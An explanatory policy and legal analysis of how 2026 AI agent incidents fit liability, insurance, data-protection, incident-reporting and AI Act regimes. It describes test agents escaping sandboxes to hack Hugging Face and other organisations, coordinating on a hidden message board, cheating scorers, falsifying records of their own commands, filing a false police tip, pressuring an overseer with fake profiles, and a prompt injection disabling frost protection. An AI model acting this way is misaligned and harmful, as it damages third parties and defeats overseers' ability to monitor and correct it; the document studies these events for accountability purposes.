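These arguments would probably never matter, because the data was professional and the directive doesn't cover that type of loss. A company that owned the data couldn't claim at all, and since Lemkin got the data back, there was much less to compensate. The customer would have no claim under the directive even if an engineer, Replit's chief executive and a judge all agreed that the agent was defective. A hobbyist who lost the only copy of years of family history would have a much better case.

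That leaves the contract. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service* contains a version of the company's terms that provides the service "as is" and caps liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's last six months of payments. Those terms may not have applied to Lemkin. If they did, a customer who had paid $25 a month could recover at most $150 for a lost database, unless national law made the cap unenforceable. Such laws usually protect business customers less than consumers. A company that plans to let an agent near live data should negotiate the cap beforehand, or keep backups that the agent can't reach.

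### When an attacker exploited the defect

Imagine a home agent that reads a family's email and controls their heating. While they are away in January, a stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to switch off the frost protection. The pipes burst and water ruins the ground floor.

An investigator would classify this as an attack, not a control incident, but the family can still sue the maker. If a defective product and a third party's act together caused the damage, the directive doesn't let the maker pay less because of the third party. The directive gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

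The family must first show that the agent was defective, and the attack alone doesn't prove that. No developer can make a model completely resistant to prompt injection, so the court would have to decide how much resistance the public may expect. The maker would be in a weak position if a stranger's email could turn off a safety function without anyone's approval. It could hardly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable, since researchers have written about prompt injection for years, and that defence doesn't cover a known defect that the maker couldn't fully fix.

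The maker could pay less if the family had negligently ignored a security update that would have prevented the flood. But the makers of most agents install updates themselves, so they will rarely be able to use this argument.

The directive is much less useful when an agent escapes from a laboratory test, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses responsibility for harm during testing and the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules, including those in the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. For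 now, somebody injured by an escaped test agent would have to rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.

### American courts

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed it for physical goods. If a court treats an AI system as a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence instead.

The leading case is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that strict product liability doesn't apply to software because software isn't a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Berbari and Laws stress that the ruling was limited. The mother could sue over the app's design, such as its failure to check users'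 ages, but not over what its characters said.

The ruling only let the case continue. The National Law Review reports that the court later refused to certify an early appeal, so no higher court reviewed the point at that stage. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which advises defendants, treats the product question as still open. It also discusses a New York federal ruling that required physical injury.

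The distinction between design and speech could help people harmed by agents, because excessive permissions and missing approval steps are design choices. It is also hard to see wiping a hard drive as expressing ideas, though a defendant might object that the agent's instruction to a tool is only model-generated text.

Other courts have avoided the product question. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms are not products for this purpose, but allowed young users to sue for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner notes that the court in the social media litigation also separated liability for design from liability for content. A claimant can therefore win a case about software design without proving that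 the software is a product.

Courts are now considering similar arguments about ChatGPT. By May 2026, California had grouped twelve cases for joint handling, with claims for strict liability, negligence and failure to warn, the National Law Review reports. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge in a separate federal case refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the suit, but the decision was procedural. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, describes a fundamental dispute over whether chatbots are products or services that deliver speech, and argues that the constitutional protection of speech may defeat most of these claims, including those for negligence.

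A third party's act can also matter more in America than in Europe. American courts often excuse a defendant when someone else committed a crime that the defendant couldn't have foreseen. OpenAI, which is being sued over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The maker of the hijacked heating agent might try the same defence, though prompt injection is now so familiar that a court may well consider it foreseeable.

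Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A claimant can use it against an operator as well as a maker, which helps when the agent was safe enough but the operator gave it far too much access. Records of earlier incidents are strong evidence that a company knew of a danger. The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, but a lawyer could use them to show what a careful company does. Purely financial loss remains hard to recover, because courts in many states leave it to contract law. For the Replit deletion, an American court would probably examine the same liability cap as a European one.

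Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and create a national right to sue over defective ones. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

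### When a regulator can order a recall

A court can compensate a family whose house an AI agent flooded, but a product safety regulator can stop the agent from flooding other homes. The EU AI Act counts taking a system out of service or disabling it as a recall, so nothing has to be sent back. The provider of an online agent could disable it for all its customers within minutes.

Under the EU's AI Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. For now, though, authorities will probably have to rely mostly on older laws for particular products, such as cars, machinery and medical devices, because the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for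 high-risk systems.

American recall powers also depend on the type of product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. The Food and Drug Administration can order one when a medical device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Neither agency has to decide whether the cause was a programmer's mistake or something dangerous a model learned. A coding agent that repeatedly deletes databases has no comparable regulator.

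Companies usually recall products before anyone orders them to. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. By the time Waymo filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February 2024, it had already installed a software fix. The defect became a matter of public record because it was in a vehicle, even though there was no attacker, no leaked data and no injured person to bring a lawsuit.

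A recall can also help people who sue later. A European court must take the recall into account when judging whether a product was defective, but may not presume a defect from the recall alone. Without that limit, companies would have a reason to delay recalls.

### Which insurance policy pays

Insurers divide the same events in another way. A cyber policy typically covers data restoration, business lost during an outage and the handling of a breach. It usually applies after a security failure such as unauthorised access, and some policies also cover accidental system failures. Professional cover, which technology companies buy as "errors and omissions" insurance, pays when a customer claims that faulty work cost it money. General and product liability policies mainly cover injuries and physical damage.

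A policy's exact wording can decide which insurance covers a loss. Under the Insurance Services Office's standard American general liability form, "electronic data is not tangible property", so a deleted database doesn't count as property damage. After an incident like the one at Replit, the customer would claim on its cyber policy. The insurer might object that no security failure occurred, because the agent had valid access, and the customer would then need cover for system failures. The agent's maker would claim on its professional liability policy.

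It is less clear which insurance policy would cover the flooded house. Although there was an attack, the maker's cyber policy may not cover the damage, because cyber policies commonly exclude physical damage. Its product policy would normally cover a ruined floor, unless the insurer has excluded losses from cyberattacks or AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI. If the maker's cyber policy excludes physical damage and its product policy excludes cyberattacks or AI, the family could sue the maker and neither policy would pay.

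Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies against the directive's wider list of losses, which includes lost data and psychological injury. After an incident, a company should send the same factual account to every insurer that might have to pay, without committing to a cause. If it reports a "hack" only to its cyber insurer, and the victim's lawyers allege a design defect eight months later, the product insurer may refuse to pay because the notice came too late.

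If the family's home insurer pays for the repairs, it can also take over their claim under the directive and ask the court for the agent's logs. Insurers can afford expert witnesses and long cases more easily than most families, so they may well bring some of the first important claims.

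## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, classified under each regime

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It gave agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the agents got past the controls separating the test from the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have published accounts of the incident, so readers can check the same facts against each regime's definition.

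### What happened, and how well it is known

The technical report from OpenAI supplies most of the dates:

- **26 May:** Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
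- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** An alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own network led the company to the agents. It connected them to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced its involvement.

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part. Both ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities.

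*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

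The investigation was more independent than most, but OpenAI set its limits. The researchers spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. They also disclose that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. They didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though it is fairly credible because it makes the company look bad.

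The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve honestly. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test and had no interest in harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

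Fortune went further and concluded that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Reasoning traces that OpenAI published four weeks later contradict this for at least some agents. One agent described the attack in its trace as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead, and another refused to take part in what it called "clearly infrastructure hacking". The incident was an alignment failure, because the agents pursued something OpenAI didn't intend and no outsider directed them. It was also an ordinary security failure, because the agents exploited software flaws at both companies.

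### Security notification by the victim

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that it had been broken into but couldn't identify the model responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and suggested that the model might be a commercial one with its safety rules bypassed or one that anybody could download. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. The disclosure doesn't mention a CERT.

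The intrusion fits the definition of an incident in NIS2 because it involved unauthorized access to confidential data. It is less certain that Hugging Face had to report it, because the company would have to count as a covered provider, most plausibly of cloud computing, since customers run applications on its machines. If it does, the EU's detailed rules for digital businesses treat a successful intrusion as significant when it is "suspectedly malicious" and could severely disrupt operations. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice on 16 July, which would meet the first condition even though the investigation never found a malicious person.

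In the United States, CISA's reporting rule for critical infrastructure was not in force.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the incident. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that by 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems.

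Vulnerability disclosure worked much better. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the shared software service, about one flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the compromise. It reported others after the breach, and at least one received a CVE number. But vulnerability reports are meant to get flaws fixed, so JFrog could repair its software without anyone outside OpenAI learning that OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways out.

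The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties did not apply because they began two months after the incident. If the same thing happened now, the software's manufacturer would have to report the flaw if a "malicious actor" had exploited it, and it is unclear whether that term covers agents acting without instructions inside their own operator's network. The manufacturer would be wise to report the flaw anyway, because its other customers' software has it too.

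### Personal data

Under the GDPR, it doesn't matter whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent that escaped a test. There was plainly a breach of security, so the classification depends on whether the agents reached data about identifiable people.

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether customer data had been accessed, and it promised to contact anyone affected "as required". Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a fuller timeline that the company published later. According to that timeline, the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to hacking exercises, and operational metadata tied to search queries, but no other customer content or records.

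A record of a search is personal data if the company can link it to an account. OpenAI also reports that agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If they opened any conversations there, they almost certainly read personal data about employees.

Hugging Face therefore probably had a personal data breach. Whether it had to tell an authority within 72 hours depends on the risk to the people concerned, which is low for search metadata and could be higher for private messages. Neither company mentioned a data protection authority in its announcements, but companies often notify authorities without publicising it.

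OpenAI's own position is less clear. Its agents copied private rows from Hugging Face into public datasets, and some of those rows may have described people. OpenAI could deny being the controller, since nobody at the company decided to take this data. An authority could reply that OpenAI chose the test, the models and the safeguards. A ruling would be useful in other cases too, because the same question arises whenever an agent leaks data from somebody else's system without being told to.

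### California's decision

Pho (2026) reported on 9 September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. That is easy to accept for three of the law's four kinds of incident, because none of the accounts describes a death or an injury and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth kind, deception of the developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched ways to edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents made parts of the record show a different command from the one that ran. The law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym is a test of hacking.

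Still, the agents were trying to fool an exercise scorer, while SB 53 covers deception aimed at controls and monitoring. All the falsified records the researchers saw were small in scale. The law also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and cheating on a test is weak evidence of that. But an agent that can falsify its own logs could use the same technique to hide something much worse. California's conclusion is defensible, but a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report.

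Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of a model's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. OpenAI might still have disputed the increase in risk, but the breach would have been far more likely to qualify than under SB 53.

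### The AI Act and the European response

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch think it had to, and Küsters thinks it probably didn't.

Küsters's point that the model was unreleased applies to only part of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. The Act's research exclusion is hard to apply to a model already on sale, even one running without its usual safeguards. Under the Commission's interpretation, the unreleased model might not be excluded either if it shares a pretraining run with a model OpenAI sells.

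The Hugging Face case also does not obviously match any of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Any duty to report it therefore depends largely on the Commission's view that serious cybersecurity breaches count too.

The Commission still got involved. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and also to Anthropic, because Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests too. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later.

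Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews. The Commission can fine a company that answers a formal request incompletely or misleadingly.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. These requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. On the same day, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models" and related technical developments.

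On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter, and that the Commission had also asked the companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

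Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. To pursue that claim, the Commission wouldn't have to show that OpenAI failed to report a serious incident. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks isn't limited to a list of harms, so the AI Office could use the breach as evidence of poor risk assessment even if OpenAI was never required to report it.

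OpenAI would have some good objections. The research exclusion may still cover tests of the unreleased model, which did most of the damage. The company could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct in July, before the enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

Faisal reports that Commission officials focus on effects, so that the exclusion no longer covers a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. That reading would be considerably broader than the Commission's published interpretation, and a much better rule, because it depends on what the agent did to other people. The courts would have to decide whether the Act's wording supports it.

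### The federal definition, in hindsight

The US agencies published their definition of a control incident in October, three months after the breach. The breach would clearly have met that definition if it had existed in July. OpenAI instructed the agents to hack only the targets in their exercises, and this limit was clear enough that it appeared in some agents' reasoning traces. The breach was also a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as the target.

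The message board makes it harder to judge whether an action was "uninstructed". In one case an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's system because, according to its reasoning trace, it considered this outside the task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. The instruction came from neither its operator nor an attacker, so the action still counts as uninstructed. The definition also refers to "one or more agents", which suggests treating the group as a single source.

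The answer might have been different if an outsider had found the board and posted the message, because that would have been prompt injection, which the agencies exclude. An investigator would therefore have to find out who wrote the messages that set off each harmful step, on a board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

The definition doesn't require harm or an outside victim, so it would probably have covered the agents' earlier unauthorised internet access on 26 May and their takeover of the software service in June and July. If OpenAI had followed the federal practices in May, the government might have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But someone would first have had to recognise the early events as control incidents, and OpenAI's security leaders did not.

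### Could Hugging Face sue?

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and pay outside investigators. Its best claim against OpenAI is probably negligence, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence for it. OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and it restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service. It had monitors for agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

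Hugging Face would find it hard to recover its losses in negligence because they were mainly money and staff time. In California, at least, OpenAI couldn't escape liability by arguing that its agents acted autonomously.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, and the cost of responding to an intrusion counts as a loss. However, Hugging Face would have to prove intentional unauthorised access, and the Act bars claims for negligently designed software. The intent requirement also helps answer Schneier's question of 3 August about why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act. The strongest evidence of intent would be proof that someone restarted the tests in July knowing that the agents would attack outsiders. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what the agents had been doing.

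The EU's product liability directive wouldn't help, because Hugging Face is a company.

The companies' announcements mention no legal claim and describe a partnership. OpenAI gave Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked it for its collaboration, access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. Hugging Face may well prefer this arrangement to a long and uncertain lawsuit. Others with possible claims, such as the users whose credentials the agents used, have no such arrangement, but most would struggle to show a loss worth suing over.

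### From "security incident" to misalignment

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) called the event a "security incident" and "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and recommended better alignment, so much of the evidence for the later label was available from the start.

The emphasis changed on 26 August, when OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It describes actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", calls the incident a "warning shot", and analyses how training may have encouraged the agents to cheat, persist and take on one another's goals. Wijk and colleagues, publishing on the same day, also wrote of "misalignment incidents".

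The new label had little visible effect on which public bodies acted. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. The Commission was talking to OpenAI by the end of July, while the company was still calling it a security incident. Outside alignment researchers were also already involved by 29 July. Either label would have led to the same answer in California, because most of SB 53 depends on injury or catastrophe. However, the Commission was using the term "loss of control" by October, which may have influenced its questions.

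Labels mattered much more inside OpenAI, before the breach. In early July the company treated the agents' takeover of the software service as an infrastructure problem. Its security team removed exposed credentials, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service. Those steps are sensible against an ordinary intruder, but the agents went back to the same tests and soon found another way out. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July response didn't understand its significance. If they had called the takeover an alignment failure as well as a security problem, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests switched off.

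OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that alerts about misaligned behaviour go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to classify the incident first.

| Regime | Trigger met? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Security notification (NIS2) | Probably, if Hugging Face is a covered provider | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public; its disclosure mentions no CERT |
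| Personal data (GDPR) | Probably a breach; the duty to notify depends on the risk | Hugging Face promised to contact anyone affected |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state; the deception clause is arguable | The state required no report |
| EU AI Act: reporting a serious incident | Disputed | OpenAI told the AI Office |
| EU AI Act: assessing and reducing risk | Undecided | The AI Office sent formal requests; Bloomberg reports that proceedings are in preparation |
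| US federal definition of a control incident | Yes, in hindsight | None in July, because the definition dates from October |
| US computer crime law | Probably not, without proof of intent | Hugging Face reported the intrusion; Schneier was asking in August why there were no charges |
| Civil claims | Arguable in negligence, weak otherwise | The companies cooperated, and their announcements mention no claim |

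## Incidents that no authority was required to take up

Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it. In several other incidents of 2026, the people affected learned what had happened only when the company that ran the agent told them, and no law clearly required that company to tell anyone.

| Agent's operator and incident | When it happened | When someone detected it | Who heard, and when |
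|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department, 8 October |
| Anthropic: false homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | Philadelphia police, 7 October |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, when the testing firm told Google | The public, mid-September |
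| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | The organisations, from 27 July |
| UK AI Security Institute: open-source project | July | By 4 August | The public, 4 August |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers noticed first | European Commission, date undisclosed |

### Forms the agent should not have submitted

Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August through a form that anyone can open, so no break-in was involved. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised or hacked its systems. The usual reason for calling a CERT was therefore absent. Nobody was injured, so California's SB 53 didn't apply either. As Hoefer explains, the filings closely resemble a control incident, but the federal agencies published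 their definition of that term about a week after the disclosure, and their guidance is voluntary.

The White House used a harsher label, "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires a person who means to deceive, and no such person appears in these accounts. The label matched no reporting rule, but the response was still one of the strongest to any of these incidents. The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic to inform the public and the affected organisations, and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed. It stated no penalty for companies that ignore its general demand to report incidents.

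Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip after Anthropic asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty, as IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts. The site had marked the tip as spam, and no officer received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later, and their officials then met with company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

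Here too, nobody was hurt, no personal data leaked and no computer was broken into. Knowingly giving the police false information can be a crime, but a prosecutor would have to show that a person knew the information was false.

Anthropic labelled most of the behaviour it disclosed that week "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The label fits the visa filings well, because the practice form had failed to load. It fits the tip less well, since ABC News mentions no obstacle. Claude had been told to perform tasks on web pages. The better view is that this didn't include permission to lie to the police on one, but Anthropic had apparently not written that limit down. A company that wanted to avoid reporting the tip as a control incident could still argue that the model was following instructions.

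### A break-in reported as a vulnerability

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

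OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI said in the email that the model had read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It said it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

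The email's label and address made it look like a routine report. Staff found it the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, then worked until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real, which is the normal first step with a vulnerability report. If they had received an incident notification, they would more likely have started by finding out what the intruder took and who else needed to know. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

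OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. It had offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*.

Australia's rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure require the organisation whose data or systems are affected to notify, not the company whose agent accessed them. With no personal data known to be exposed, Services Australia may have had little to report to the privacy regulator. The government still responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has another argument for the AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027.

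A short warning in August, with details to follow, would have been more useful than the complete account OpenAI was waiting to give. Governments could also help, at very little cost, by publishing a 24-hour emergency contact for AI companies.

### Break-ins during tests

Irregular is a security firm that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of the test environments were connected to the real internet by mistake, and several developers' models attacked real organisations.

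Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened at three organisations. One lost credentials, and a database holding several hundred rows of its live data was exposed. Another, a security company, was compromised after the model released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. At the third, an internet-facing application was broken into. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the incident before Anthropic contacted them.

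Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. It reportedly retrieved no information. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the episode to human error. Google confirmed the episode in September. The American securities rule on cybersecurity incidents did not apply because it covers intrusions that endanger a listed company's own systems and information, not break-ins by that company's model elsewhere.

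SB 53 didn't cover any of these intrusions because they caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe. Whether the EU's duty applies to models under test is disputed, as it was after the Hugging Face breach.

The victims may also have had reporting duties. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the model in the first case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If those users were identifiable people in the EU, the victim probably had to assess a personal data breach. But its 72-hour reporting period would have started only when it became aware of the breach, about three months after the earliest of these incidents. A deadline that starts with the victim's awareness can't ensure prompt reporting when only the intruder's operator has the evidence.

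Irregular, a testing firm, could see more of the problem than any of the developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the firm considered the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue and told all four companies in late July. The public learned about the breaches one company at a time, with Google last. Because Irregular doesn't train frontier models or put them on the market, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's duties for model providers required it to tell an authority.

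Members of the US Congress responded without waiting for a report. In a letter to Anthropic on 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar raised the intrusions and the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute. In that test, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

In the British case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute labelled the event a security incident, published it on 4 August and later replayed the scenario to find out why the model acted as it did. It found that no harm resulted. Britain has no general duty to report such an event, and the public body best equipped to investigate was also the operator. The institute handled this openly, but somebody else should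 probably lead the inquiry if a government test ever does serious damage.

### Thousands of trivial edits

OpenAI's agents posted thousands of times on the German wiki without doing measurable harm. OpenAI called this misalignment and reported it to the European Commission, though it may not have been required to.

Most reporting rules base severity on the damage from one event, so a long series of small events can go unreported. A rule for agents could use the EU's method of adding up repeated cybersecurity incidents, and count uninstructed actions as one incident once they reach an agreed number or continue for longer than, say, a week. Such a rule would have required a report on the wiki episode, but not on every stray edit.

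### The operator classifies first

In most of these cases, the company that ran the agent had classified the incident before anyone else could check. That is partly unavoidable because the company has the logs, but the laws reinforce it by leaving developers to judge whether an incident meets the definition.

Anthropic has changed its account of its own incidents, which shows that a first label can be unreliable even when a company is trying to be open. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around the model). The models had been told they had no internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation.

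In September, Anthropic called the same events misalignment. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the incident record after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

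The July label was also more flattering to Anthropic, and it appeared in a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. That doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic published the correction itself and described the incidents as serious. But an authority that received only the July account might have closed the case as a configuration error. Reporting rules should require a company to send an amended report if it revises its account of the cause.

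Companies have several reasons to choose a mild label, or to stay quiet.

Fischer and Presta observe that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack somebody. A candid report could change that. Hoefer notes that it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want. A vague report is legally safer for the company, though much less useful to everyone else.

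The company that searches hardest for incidents will find the most and may look the most careless. Soon after Anthropic briefed the White House on its cases, it received a public warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. A competitor that had never searched its records would have had nothing to report and would have received no warning.

Google's parent company is listed on the stock market, and Anthropic filed for a listing in October. A listing gives a company reasons both to withhold and to disclose incidents, because bad news can depress the share price but hiding a serious risk from investors can lead to lawsuits. Companies may also worry about the government's reaction. According to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), Anthropic warned in its securities filing that its public statements on AI regulation and safety could bring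 heightened government scrutiny, including immigration action against its staff. The warning concerned its policy positions, but a company with that worry may also hesitate to report its failures to the federal government.

However, there is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic care about more than avoiding embarrassment, because they could have kept most of what they found private. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the three incidents within a day, started notifying the victims three days after that, and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion that Services Australia might never have discovered, and ABC News reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

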